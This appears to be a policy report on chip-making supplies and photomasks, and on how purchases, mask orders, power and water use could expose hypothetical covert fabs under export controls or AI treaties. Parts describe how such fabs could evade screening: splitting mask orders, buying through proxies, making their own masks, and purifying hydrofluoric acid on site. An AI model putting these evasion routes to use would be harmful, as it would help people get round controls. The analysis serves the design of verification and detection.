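The two figures for KrF resist are a year or so apart, which doesn't easily explain how much they differ, and they may count different things. Shi says one maker, Beijing Kempur, already supplies several Chinese fabs and is starting trial production at a plant that can make about 1,000 tonnes a year. Nata Opto-electronic, the only Chinese company that sells immersion resist in commercial volume for 28 nm chips, earned a little over 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) from all its resists in 2025.

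Shelf life limits how much resist a fab can usefully store. The light-sensitive compound slowly decomposes and particles form in the liquid, so the same dose of light no longer prints the same line. Refrigeration slows this, but some resists separate if they freeze. Shelf life is counted from the date of manufacture, so if a bottle spends two months with dealers, the fab has two months less to use it. A fab can test expired resist and adjust the exposure, and Fab A would have more room to do so than Fab B. Even so, storing more than a year or two's supply would be risky.

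### How much resist a fab uses

Suppose Fab A starts 1,000 wafers a month, coats each one 25 times and uses 2 ml a coat:

1,000 × 25 × 2 ml = 50 litres a month

The layer count looks reasonable for a 180 nm chip. Founder Securities estimates that more complex chips, at 130 to 90 nm, have about 20 i-line layers. That is more than half of their layers, which implies a total of 20 to 40. The 25 coats also allow for test wafers and repeated work beyond the 20 exposures assumed earlier for Fab A's stepper.

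The 2 ml figure is harder to check because fabs seldom publish it. Older tracks may use 3 to 5 ml on a 200 mm wafer, while a track that wets the wafer with solvent first can use 1 ml or less. Fab A's real use could therefore be anywhere from about 25 to 125 litres. The physical minimum is about 0.1 ml, which is enough to leave a film half a micrometre thick on a 200 mm wafer (a volume of 0.016 ml) if resin makes up 15% of the liquid. The track throws away any resist beyond that.

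Fifty litres weighs roughly 50 kg and fills about 13 one-gallon bottles, the usual container, which would fit in a large refrigerator. Japan alone shipped about 1,900 tonnes of resist and related chemicals to China in May 2026, some 38,000 times as much. South Korea paid an average of $150 a kilogram for Japanese products in this customs category in 2018. At that price, Fab A would spend $90,000 a year. Chip-grade KrF resist probably costs more, since the category also includes cheaper chemicals, but even at three times the price, Fab A's spending would be under 0.01% of the $3.3 billion world market that Shi cites for 2025.

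Four immersion scanners could support 10,000 wafers a month at Fab B. A 7 nm process has more than 35 immersion layers, according to Founder Securities. At that output, with 40 coats of immersion resist and 35 coats of other resists per wafer, again at 2 ml each, the fab would use 800 litres of immersion resist and 700 litres of other resists a month.

If immersion resist costs $1,000 a litre (an assumption, since prices are private), Fab B spends $9.6 million a year on it. That is about 0.3% of the world resist market, but more than three times Nata's entire resist revenue. A supplier would notice gaining or losing a customer of that size, but would hardly notice Fab A.

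### Hydrofluoric acid

Hydrofluoric acid, a solution of hydrogen fluoride in water, dissolves silicon dioxide but barely affects silicon, so chipmakers use it to strip oxide films and clean wafers. According to *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019), producers make hydrogen fluoride from sulphuric acid and fluorspar, a common mineral. Traces of arsenic and phosphorus remain after this step, and both change how silicon conducts electricity, so chipmakers need a much purer product.

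In 2019 Japan reportedly made 70% of the hydrogen fluoride used for etching, although it produced less than 5% of all hydrogen fluoride. Japanese companies bought crude hydrogen fluoride from China and purified it. Refrigerant makers, oil refiners and aluminium producers also use hydrogen fluoride or chemicals made from it, so crude supplies are plentiful.

Fab A's purchases of the acid would be hard to pick out. If it used 100 g per wafer, it would need 1.2 tonnes a year, whereas South Korea imported about 41,000 tonnes from Japan in 2018. The acid keeps for a year or more in a suitable plastic container, though the container slowly releases impurities into it. Safety limits the size of a stockpile more than shelf life does, because a spill can kill and local authorities may restrict how much a site can hold.

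Hydrogen fluoride is on export-control lists because weapons makers can use it, as Goodman and colleagues note. Exporters in many countries therefore already check who is buying it. But a buyer with a plausible metal-cleaning or glass-etching business would pass most checks, and could purify the acid at the fab with specialised equipment.

### Japan's controls on South Korea in 2019

On 1 July 2019, Japan announced tighter controls on exports of three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used mainly in displays. From 4 July, exporters needed a separate licence for each contract instead of a bulk licence. The Korea Economic Institute's *Disrupting Supply Chains* stresses that this was a threat of denial, not an export ban. Companies feared waits of up to three months, but Japan approved some shipments of photoresist and hydrogen fluoride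 in August.

Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, measured the effect of Japan's restrictions by comparing the restricted exports with exports of other Japanese products and exports to other destinations. Hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019 and had not recovered by 2021. South Korea's monthly imports of the chemical from Japan fell from $5.29 million to $0.68 million over about a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Year After Japan's Export Restrictions*.

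South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride barely changed. Buyers turned to Taiwan and the United States within the first quarter, and Korean companies such as Soulbrain learned to make high-purity acid within about a year. Makioka and Zhang report in their published summary that Japanese companies' plants in South Korea also raised production. Asia Business Daily found no major damage to Korean industry after a year.

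The case is a poor test of whether denying resist works. Japan restricted mainly EUV resist, which made up less than 1% by weight of the customs category. Even so, the value of resist imports from Belgium rose by an estimated 947.5% in the first quarter of the controls. Most of the rise came from a higher price per kilogram, as would be expected if Belgium had begun shipping EUV resist at $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram. Samsung was reportedly buying from a Belgian joint venture part-owned by JSR, so a Japanese company helped its customer get around the controls. In December Japan allowed three-year bulk licences for some resist sales, and in 2023 it lifted the controls.

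There is little sign of lost chip production. Makioka and Zhang found that the quantity of Korean chip exports fell in the last quarter of 2019, but they warn that demand for memory was weak at the time. They also found that imports of chipmaking tools from the Netherlands fell by 98.6% for one quarter, and suggest that fabs put off buying tools because they lacked chemicals. The memory slump seems a better explanation, and a few large deliveries can dominate a quarter's figures.

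An unsanctioned fab would not have the friendly governments and large chemical companies that South Korea had, but it would also need far less acid. If Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States all refused to sell to Fab A, it would need only one dealer willing to sell it 100 kg a month.

### Neon and helium in wartime

More than 95% of the gas in a KrF or ArF laser is neon, which carries energy from the electrical discharge to small amounts of fluorine and either krypton or argon. Large plants that separate air for steelworks collect neon as a by-product, and specialist firms purify it. Chipmaking lasers are the largest use of neon, but signs, other lasers and very-low-temperature refrigeration also use it.

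War in Ukraine has disrupted neon supply twice. In 2014 the price rose by 600%, and chipmakers paid more and recycled their gas, according to Goodman and colleagues. In March 2022 the Russian invasion stopped two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, which had purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Prices multiplied again, but chipmakers had built up stocks and found other suppliers since 2014, and no major chipmaker reported closing a line for lack of neon. World chip sales rose by about 3% that year. By October SK Hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from a new South Korean source, and prices had largely come down by 2023.

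Fab A could outlast a shortage even more easily. If its laser takes 100 litres of gas at each weekly refill, it would use 5,200 litres a year, and a 50-litre cylinder filled to 150 times atmospheric pressure holds 7,500. Pure neon never spoils, so ten cylinders would last 14 years. The laser also needs a small amount of fluorine mixture, which reacts slowly with its cylinder and may last only a year or two. Ten busy scanners at Fab B, each using four times as much neon, would need about 28 cylinders a year, and the fab could store several years' supply fairly easily.

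Helium has many more uses than neon. Fabs blow it behind wafers to cool them during etching, and also use it to carry other gases and find leaks. Hospitals, welders, laboratories and rocket companies buy it too. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that the Iran war has cut off about 30% of world supply. Other unreactive gases would cost far more.

Taiwan was badly exposed to the helium shortage because it bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By mid-July the United States had become the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July, and Hsiao (2026,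 *China's temporary helium export ban*) takes this as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last. The United States added helium to its list of critical materials in October because of the gas's role in chipmaking (St. John 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

Large buyers took months to replace their Qatari helium and paid more for the replacement. They could not store helium for long, because most of it is shipped as a liquid, which boils away within weeks. Fab A could use compressed helium in cylinders, which keeps for years and is widely sold to welders. The loss of 30% of global helium supply has raised the chip industry's costs without stopping production, so a targeted refusal to sell seems unlikely to stop one small fab.

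Other materials have also become more expensive this year. *Naphtha supply risk adds pressure to semiconductor materials* (Chiang, 2026) reported in July that the war had raised the cost of naphtha, an oil product used to make many industrial chemicals, but had not yet caused a direct chip shortage. *Hydrofluoric Acid Prices Climb* (Zafar, 2026) reported that demand for AI chips was pushing up hydrofluoric acid prices too. An investigator who saw a fab suddenly place larger orders in such a year would have to consider that it might only be stocking up.

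### Specialty gases

Some gases have few uses outside electronics. Fabs use tungsten hexafluoride to deposit the metal that connects transistors to the wiring above, and hardly anyone else needs it. Arsine and phosphine supply the arsenic and phosphorus for doping silicon, and makers of LEDs and some solar cells buy them too. Nitrogen trifluoride cleans deposition chambers in chip and display factories. Silane, which deposits silicon, has a large market in solar cells. Ordinary nitrogen is useless for tracking, because a fab can extract it from the air on site.

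Most of these gases keep for at least a year in a sound cylinder, and a small fab uses so little that a single cylinder of arsine could supply Fab A's implanter for months. Arsine's toxicity is therefore more useful to investigators than its scarcity. A few litres can kill, so in many countries a buyer needs special cabinets, gas alarms and a permit, and carriers keep records of each delivery. A local fire service may learn from those records that someone is handling semiconductor gases, though a legitimate LED maker would look much the same. An owner could also use solid arsenic and phosphorus sources for the implanter, which are less convenient but attract less attention.

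### Japan and China since 2025

Relations between Japan and China worsened in November 2025, when Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japanese forces might respond to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Rumours soon followed that Japan had stopped selling resist to China. Japan's chief cabinet secretary denied them in December, Shi reports, but more detailed versions circulated in mid-2026. According to these, the four big Japanese makers had refused new orders for ArF and EUV resist, and China's imports of chip-grade resist had fallen by 95% to 111 tonnes in the first quarter.

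Shi checked the claim against Chinese customs data, which record these imports of resist from Japan:

| Month in 2026 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| January | 1,622 |
| February | 1,495 |
| March | 1,958 |
| April | 1,910 |
| May | 1,939 |

A 95% fall to 111 tonnes would mean losing about 2,100 tonnes in one quarter, which should be obvious in these totals. Shi is probably right that the fall did not happen.

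But the totals can't rule out a smaller, more damaging cut. If China buys $300 million of ArF resist a year at $1,000 a kilogram, it imports about 25 tonnes a month. If those imports stopped completely, the total would fall by little more than 1%, far less than it ordinarily changes between January and February. Tracking resist with customs data would require a separate code for each type.

中财网's *光刻胶国产替代加速 ArF验证突破引爆供应链重构* (2026), an item on a Chinese investor site, states that Japan has reviewed sales of ArF and EUV resist one by one since late 2025, with waits of up to 90 days. This could be true even if volumes held up, but Japan has announced no such policy, and investors in Chinese resist companies gain from the story. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of the shelf life of bottled resist, so suppliers would have to get the licence before making it.

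China has acted more openly, and some of its measures target its own imports. In January it banned exports to Japan of goods with military uses and began an inquiry into cheap Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit thin films. China complained that imports from Japan had grown since 2022 while prices fell by 31%, DW reported. In June China barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese entities and put 20 more on a watch list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026).

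Since 8 September, Chinese importers of Japanese dichlorosilane have had to pay deposits of up to 99.2% (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). Japan is the leading producer of the purest grade. China would be unlikely to make the gas so much more expensive for its own fabs unless it thought Chinese suppliers could fill most of the gap. That may be right, since dichlorosilane is also a by-product of making silicon for solar panels, an industry China dominates. Fabs will have to test the Chinese gas before they can rely on it, and three months is too short to judge the result.

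Chinese buyers are adapting in the same way with resist. Chipmakers are adjusting their processes to suit domestic products, according to Founder Securities, and Shi notes that they could also turn to South Korea, which built its own ArF resist industry after 2019. TrendForce reports that China aims to be 40% self-sufficient in resist by 2026, compared with the roughly 15% Shi gives for 2024. *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese companies are gaining on Japanese rivals in chip materials as a whole. However, immersion resist remains one of the hardest gaps to close.

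### Which purchases would reveal a fab, and which refusals would stop it

Resist is the best of these materials for finding Fab A because its type indicates which kind of machine the buyer uses. A company that regularly buys KrF resist almost certainly has access to a KrF stepper. Universities buy it too, but few would need 13 gallons a month. The resist maker or its distributor would know the delivery address, and would probably expect a new customer to ask for technical help.

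This works only if sellers look for small orders and report them. The owner could split the purchases, use a distributor that asks few questions, or pay an established fab to order a little extra. A commercial fab that uses 1,000 litres of KrF resist a month could add Fab A's 50 litres without drawing attention.

Stopping Fab A this way would be harder. If the fab were in China, its first supplier would probably be Chinese, and even the low estimate of Chinese KrF resist production would easily cover its needs. If KrF resist makes up a third of the $771 million that China spent on resist in 2024, a 3% share for Chinese makers is worth nearly $8 million, more than 80 times Fab A's yearly bill at $150 a kilogram. Outside China, if every maker refused to sell to the fab, it could have to stop once its stock expired. But a small chemical workshop could also produce the 50 litres a month it needs.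 A skilled chemist could try to make a crude KrF resist from purchased ingredients, or the owner could reduce the need for KrF resist by using an i-line stepper for the coarser layers. Either would probably lower the yield.

Immersion resist gives governments the most influence over Fab B, because China imports nearly all of it and stocks soon expire. If Japan, South Korea and the United States jointly refused to sell it, Fab B would begin to suffer within about six months to a year. It would then have to use domestic resist designed for 28 nm chips, and its yield would probably fall until suppliers improved their formulas, which could take years. This forecast is a judgement based on the chemistry and the size of Chinese production, because no government has openly tried such a refusal. Shi expects higher costs and new testing but no shutdown.

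If suppliers cut off only Fab B, other Chinese fabs that buy immersion resist for ordinary chips could pass some on to it. Fab B needs 800 litres a month, or about 211 one-gallon bottles. To prevent this, suppliers would have to ration every Chinese buyer or cut them all off. Cutting them all off would give Chinese competitors all the business of a country that accounts for 28.2% of world resist demand by Shi's figures.

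Like orders for laser chambers, resist orders are more useful for estimating how much Fab B makes. Suppliers may know of an increase early, since order windows for electronic materials have lengthened to six months, according to Wang (2026) in *AI chip complexity stretches electronic materials order windows to six months*. But a supplier in Japan has no general duty to report these volumes to a government, and a Chinese supplier won't report them to a foreign one.

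| Material | Purchases reveal Fab A | Refusal stops Fab A | Purchases show Fab B's output | Refusal stops Fab B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KrF resist | Possibly, if sellers report small orders | Only if every maker joins | Roughly | Unlikely with Chinese supply growing |
| Immersion resist | Fab A doesn't use it | No effect | Yes, if suppliers share figures | Could cut output for a year or more |
| Hydrofluoric acid | No, too many other users | No | Weakly | No, China can purify its own |
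| Neon | No, a cylinder lasts over a year | No | Weakly, because fabs recycle and store it | No |
| Helium | No | No | No | Raises costs |
| Arsine, phosphine and tungsten hexafluoride | Sometimes, through safety permits | Unlikely, because it needs so little | Roughly | Unlikely for long |

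## Photomasks

A mask shop, the company or department that makes photomasks, receives the layout of the chip, whereas a resist maker can infer what kind of lithography tool a customer has but not what the customer is making. A government could therefore require mask shops to check who is ordering, for which fab and for what chip. The check has to come early, because a fab that already has its masks can go on using them for years.

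### From blank to finished mask

A mask begins as a square quartz plate, six inches across and a quarter of an inch thick. The blank maker polishes the plate and coats it with a film that blocks light, usually a chromium compound, and often adds a layer of resist. EUV light doesn't pass through quartz, so an EUV blank has a mirror of alternating molybdenum and silicon layers, with absorbing material on top.

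Photronics' *Form 10-K*, the 2025 annual report of a large American mask maker, describes the remaining steps. The mask shop converts the customer's layout into instructions for its writing machine. Before or during this conversion, engineers apply optical proximity correction, which slightly distorts the shapes so that they print correctly despite the blur of the lens.

The writer then draws the pattern in the resist with a laser or an electron beam. An electron-beam writer typically takes eight hours or more per mask. Newer multi-beam writers use many beams at once and take the same time regardless of the shapes in the pattern, according to Semiconductor Digest. The shop then develops the resist, etches the pattern into the film and strips off the remaining resist.

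A stepper would copy any flaw in the mask into every exposure, so the shop compares the finished pattern with the design data. It repairs defects one by one, for example by removing surplus material with a focused electron or ion beam, as *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* explains. It then cleans the mask and mounts a thin transparent membrane, the pellicle, a few millimetres from the pattern. Dust that lands on the pellicle is out of focus, so it doesn't print.

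### How many masks, and at what price

Fab A needs about 20 masks for its controller, one for each exposure. Fab B needs about 75 for an AI processor, if each coat of resist assumed earlier uses a different mask. Aki Fujimura, head of the mask-software company D2S, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that some chips needed more than 100 masks before EUV reduced the number of exposures.

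Published prices are approximate. The table compares prices from SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* with 2016 figures from AMD's technology chief, Mark Papermaster, which Baas reproduces in a university lecture.

| Node | SemiAnalysis | Papermaster, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 90–45 nm | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | – |
| 28 nm | Over $1 million | $2 million |
| 16/14 nm | – | $4 million |
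| 7 nm | Over $10 million | $8–10 million |
| 3 nm | Towards $40 million | – |

The price of a mask set falls as its node ages. A 45 nm set cost more than $1 million at first and costs far less now, according to Christopher Progler of Photronics in Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*. A 180 nm set probably costs $100,000 or less today. If each fab made a single design for a year, a $100,000 set would cost Fab A about $8 a wafer and a $10 million set would cost Fab B about $83 a wafer, which is too little to make either fab's operators give up.

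### Who makes them

Photronics buys its quartz blanks mainly from Japan and South Korea. Hoya, Shin-Etsu and AGC, all Japanese, are among the leading blank makers. The main suppliers of advanced electron-beam writers are NuFlare in Japan and IMS Nanofabrication in Austria. Mycronic in Sweden and Heidelberg Instruments in Germany make laser writers. Photronics usually waits a year or more for new writing and inspection equipment.

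Merchant mask shops sell to anyone, while captive shops belong to a chipmaker. Japan's Tekscend had 37.8% of the merchant market for chip masks in 2024, according to Envalith. Photronics has 11 plants, two of them in China, and names Dai Nippon Printing, Hoya, Taiwan Mask and two companies in Shenzhen among its competitors. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC all have captive shops.

### What a mask order shows

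A mask order contains more clues about a fab than an order for acid or gas does. The narrowest lines and the number of layers indicate the node. The pattern's size and the alignment marks, which differ between makes of stepper, indicate which machine will use the mask. If the register of machines described earlier existed, a mask shop could ask for the stepper's serial number and check that its model fits the order.

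The shop also gets to know its customers. Photronics had about 636 customers in 2025, few enough for a compliance department to check each one. Before a new customer's first regular order, Photronics and the customer generally go through a qualification process to make sure that the masks suit the customer's production.

However, mask orders are a poor guide to output. Photronics tells its investors that demand for masks depends on how many new designs customers release, not on how many chips they sell. Fab B could double its wafer starts without ordering another mask, but its resist supplier would notice the change within weeks.

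### What a screening duty would require

The mask shop would have to identify the customer, the customer's owners and anyone the customer is buying for. It would also need the fab's address, confirmed by the fab itself, because chip designers often order masks for a fab that someone else owns.

The shop would then compare the layout with an approved design. Optical proximity correction moves a large share of the shapes in a layout, so the shop would have to apply the fab's corrections to the approved layout and look for differences between the result and the customer's file. Comparing digital fingerprints of the files wouldn't work, since a fingerprint changes if even one shape moves. At 180 nm the corrections are small, so the shop could overlay the uncorrected approved layout on the customer's file and investigate any large mismatch.

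Every layer needs this check. Some chips share their transistor layers with other designs and differ only in the wiring above, so a buyer could get an approved mask set and replace a few wiring masks. A buyer could also split an order between two shops so that neither sees the whole chip. To catch split orders, shops would need a shared record of which layers of each approved design have already been ordered, and from which shop.

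Honest customers need their masks quickly. Photronics sometimes has to deliver the first few within 24 hours of receiving the data, and much of its work ships within three weeks, so a two-week review before any delivery would be a long delay. A mask shop could instead send the masks for the early layers at once and hold back the last ones until the review is complete. The fab could start its wafers on time, but it couldn't finish a working chip without the missing masks.

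#### The American rule for foundries

The United States already requires something similar of foundries, which make chips for other companies. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* added a presumption that certain advanced logic chips are restricted AI processors. A foundry can overcome the presumption if an approved designer vouches for the chip's performance, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company attests that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That threshold will later rise for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The current version of the rule is in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

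The company can estimate the number by multiplying the chip's area by the transistor density of the process. At about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of a 7 nm process, a chip under 300 mm² has fewer than about 30 billion transistors and passes. In a close case, the company can count the transistors in the layout file with standard design software. A mask shop could do the same calculation before the first wafer is made.

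In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) left fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips. It also requires foreign foundries to look into who owns their customers. These duties apply to foundries and packaging companies, not to independent mask shops. The government approves designers rather than individual designs, so it has no library of layouts that a mask shop could check an order against. A transistor limit would not catch Fab A's controllers, which might have a few million transistors at most.

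### Trade secrets and what a layout gives away

Customers give their layouts to a mask shop in confidence, and Photronics warns investors that a cyberattack could expose customers' information. A government archive of approved layouts would be an even more attractive target. It would be safer for the designer to keep the reference file and send the shop an encrypted copy for each check. The government would then receive the names of the customer and fab, the number of layers and the result, but no layout. Rival governments would still have to trust the shops, and a Chinese designer is unlikely to send an AI processor's layout to a checker under American control.

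Comparing a customer's design with an approved one can reveal a forbidden change without anyone working out what the chip does. For example, if the approved controller contains a circuit that blocks unauthorised programs, and the customer's version adds a wire that bypasses it, the comparison would flag the wire. Someone must first have understood the approved design well enough to trust it, but the mask shop doesn't have to repeat that work for each order.

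A design with no approved reference is much harder to judge. The layout contains shapes for transistors and wires, and an analyst has to recognise the logic gates they form and trace the connections to produce a netlist, a list of gates and how they connect. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes how analysts who start with a finished chip must first remove its layers and photograph each one, with errors at every stage. A mask shop can skip these steps because it already has the exact shapes.

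The analyst then has to find larger units, such as an adder or an encryption circuit, among possibly billions of gates. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) lists methods that examine the logical function of groups of gates, their behaviour in simulations and the boundaries between modules. According to *Reversing the Clock* (2026), the layout also provides clues that conventional netlist analysis ignores, such as the routing and spacing of wires. But the tools are immature. Karadağ and colleagues tested the 30 sets of published tools and data from their survey and could reproduce the main results with only seven.

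An AI processor should still be fairly easy to recognise, because it contains many copies of the same multiplying circuits beside large blocks of memory. A controller is difficult to judge because its purpose depends on software, and the same chip could run a water pump or a drone. An owner could also make field-programmable gate arrays, chips that users can configure as almost any digital circuit. Many of these load their configuration from a separate memory each time they start, so the mask shop would see only a general-purpose chip.

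### Once the fab has its masks

A projection stepper never presses the mask against the wafer, so the mask wears slowly. Light at 193 nm can gradually form a haze of crystals on it, but a shop can clean the mask and replace the pellicle. If a mask set lasts for 100,000 wafers, Fab A could use one for more than eight years at 1,000 wafers a month. That lifetime is an assumption, but a set that lasted for only 10,000 wafers would still allow ten months of production, or about 30 million controllers.

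Refusing to supply masks therefore has little effect on a fab that already has a set. The 20 plates for Fab A weigh about 6.5 kg and would fit in a suitcase, so the owner could keep a spare set elsewhere. An inspector who found a set would have good evidence of what the fab makes, and could stop production for a while by taking both.

A fab that uses EUV masks has to go back to its mask supplier more often than one that uses only DUV masks, but Fab B has no EUV scanners. Ezequiel Russell of the memory maker Micron says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that EUV masks don't last as long as DUV masks, and that a chipmaker that runs them without pellicles has to clean them more often and keep duplicates.

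### What export rules cover

American controls on masks depend mainly on the light source and on how precisely a writer works.

| Item | Where exports need an American licence |
|---|---|
| EUV masks | Worldwide, with exceptions for some partner countries |
| EUV blanks, and phase-shift masks for light below 245 nm | China and some other countries, with an exception for many friendly ones |
| The most precise mask writers | Most countries outside the closest US allies |
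| EUV pellicles, machines to make them, and EUV mask inspection tools | China and other countries under a US arms embargo |
| Older masks, ordinary blanks and less precise writers | A few countries, on anti-terrorism grounds |

Phase-shift masks sharpen the image by making light waves from neighbouring areas partly cancel each other. The rule's 245 nm wavelength limit covers phase-shift masks for Fab B's immersion scanners, which use 193 nm light, but not those for Fab A's KrF stepper, which uses 248 nm light. The rule also exempts phase-shift masks for many memory chips. The last row of the table excludes masks for "unembargoed" chips, which probably include many simple controllers.

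Restrictions on named buyers and on advanced Chinese fabs can also apply to masks. Photronics warns that American rules could stop its foreign plants from making or delivering masks for restricted companies. A Chinese mask shop with no American connection would have much less reason to comply.

### How Fab A could avoid a mask shop

Fab A's simplest choice is to order masks from a merchant shop under a start-up's name, though screening would make this risky. The owner could instead make the masks, because old nodes don't need a precise writer. A stepper that shrinks the pattern fourfold prints a 180 nm line from a 720 nm line on the mask. A good laser writer can draw that and would fall well below the threshold of the strictest American control. Laser writers make most of the world's masks, according to Semiconductor Digest, so used ones are easier to find than advanced electron-beam machines.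 UCSB NanoFab's *Tutorial* explains the process to university researchers, who also use laser-written masks.

Fab A could even tolerate poor mask inspection. If one exposure prints 50 small controllers, a fatal defect on the mask ruins one chip in 50. A large AI processor may fill the whole exposure, so the same defect would ruin every chip Fab B made with that mask.

An electron-beam tool can also write directly on the wafer without a mask, but this is very slow. If each of 20 layers takes ten hours to write, one wafer takes 200 hours and 100 wafers take more than two years. That would be far too slow for Fab B, but Fab A would have a few hundred thousand controllers by the end. The strictest American control covers direct-write tools with a beam of 15 nm or less, or an overlay error below 27 nm. Fab A can accept about 60 nm of overlay error, so an older tool outside that control would be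 accurate enough.

### Fab B's own mask shop

A fab like SMIC can make masks in its own shop, where a screening duty has no effect unless China enforces it. Chipmakers with their own shops also have an advantage in using curved mask shapes, which make printing more reliable, because these shapes require lithography engineers and mask makers to work closely together, according to a panellist in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key*.

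Foreign governments would have to focus on the shop's writers and blanks instead. At 12 hours a mask, one writer could make the 40 immersion masks for a new processor in 20 days, so Fab B needs only one or two good writers. Blocking new sales won't help much if the fab already has those. Withdrawing service might, since a broken writer would delay every new design and the fab would have few other writers to take parts from.

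Blanks need regular replacement, but in small numbers. Ten new designs a year would use about 750, plus some for rejected masks. At a third of a kilogram each, 750 blanks weigh only about a quarter of a tonne, and blanks without resist should keep for years. If Japan and South Korea stopped selling advanced blanks to China, Fab B could continue to print its existing processors. It would have trouble introducing new ones only after its stock ran out, and only if Chinese blank makers hadn't caught up by then.

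## Detecting a hidden fab from combined signals: a worked example

A mask order, a used stepper or a few gallons of resist can each have an innocent explanation. To find a hidden fab, investigators would have to combine many such signals and estimate how likely it is that a fab exists given all of them. The arithmetic is simple, but for Fab A the result is less encouraging than a list of suspicious purchases might suggest.

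### What researchers have proposed

Most research on verifying compliance with AI treaties concerns data centres and devotes a few pages at most to hidden fabs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) covers them in an appendix on tracking advanced AI chips under a treaty. Inspectors would catch a declared fab that under-reports its output by putting sensors on its tools or power supply, checking its purchases and watching its gates. To find undeclared tools, they would search the fab and compare the building with its plans to check for secret rooms. To find an undeclared fab, governments would use satellites to watch for construction and monitor suppliers' sales for purchases that no declared fab explains. They could then demand a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspicious site at short notice.

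Satellite monitoring requires no permission, but the rest of this plan requires suppliers to open their sales records and the host country to admit inspectors. Baker's hypothetical treaty covers only cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them, so it would not cover Fab A. He considers the design reliable partly because similar methods have worked in nuclear arms control.

The nuclear record is less reassuring about undeclared sites. Baker finds that Iran was typical, because the IAEA also relied mainly on intelligence tips in Syria and North Korea, and in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War. An agency that monitored fabs would probably depend on tips too.

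*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need. Governments can use satellites, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers without the suspect country's consent, but they need its consent to inspect a fab. Inspectors could then use the fab's floor area and number of lithography tools to work out the most chips it could make.

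*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds a chain of custody, in which companies document each transfer and storage of components along the chip supply chain. Scher and Thiergart think countries could begin inspecting fabs within a year if they had the political will. They are less confident about tracking raw materials, because these may not be specific enough to AI chips. Another reason for doubt is that Fab A needs only small quantities of acid and gas.

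*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each meant to work even if the others fail. Three rely on devices in or near AI chips, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Satellite images are only a supplement, since a determined state could evade them. The proposed chain of custody follows AI chips from the factory to destruction, so it would miss chips from an undetected fab.

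None of these works reports a trial against a team that was trying to hide a fab. Wasil and colleagues recommend such exercises, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies they describe have not yet been built or stress-tested. The feasibility ratings in Scher and Thiergart are rough estimates.

Fabs also get uneven attention in proposals for AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals, of which two include export controls on fab equipment and three include fab inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert fab could not make frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex. That is a good reason to expect that Fab B could not stay hidden for long, but it is little evidence about a plant that makes 180 nm controllers.

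### What each fab would show

In 2002 Eric Williams, Robert Ayres and Miriam Heller estimated that making a memory chip took about 1.5 kWh of electricity and 20 litres of water per square centimetre of wafer, for chips of roughly the same generation as Fab A's process. At that rate, a 200 mm wafer (314 cm²) would need about 470 kWh and 6,300 litres. At 1,000 wafers a month, Fab A would draw about 0.65 MW and use about 200 cubic metres of water a day. Its fans and air conditioning have to run however few wafers it makes, so 1 to 2 MW is a more realistic guess. A hospital or a large cold store can draw as much power.

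TSMC is the best guide to Fab B's electricity and water use. In 2023, it used roughly 25 billion kWh and 100 million cubic metres of water and shipped about 12 million 300 mm-equivalent wafers. That is about 2,100 kWh and 8.3 cubic metres of water per wafer. These averages cover many nodes and include offices, so they could easily be off by half for a 7 nm line. At these rates, Fab B would draw nearly 30 MW and use about 2,700 cubic metres of water a day to make 10,000 wafers a month.

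| Signal | Fab A | Fab B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool purchases | About 40 used machines | Hundreds of tools, including four immersion scanners |
| Engineers' travel | A few contractors for some weeks | Installation teams for a year or more, then regular service visits |
| Supplies | 50 litres of KrF resist a month | 800 litres of immersion resist a month |
| Power | 1–2 MW | Nearly 30 MW |
| Water | About 200 cubic metres a day | About 2,700 cubic metres a day |
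| Waste | One or two tonnes of calcium fluoride a year | Regular truckloads |
| Construction | Refit of a warehouse | New building, electrical substation, gas and water plants |
| Recruitment | Perhaps 50 people | 1,000 or more |

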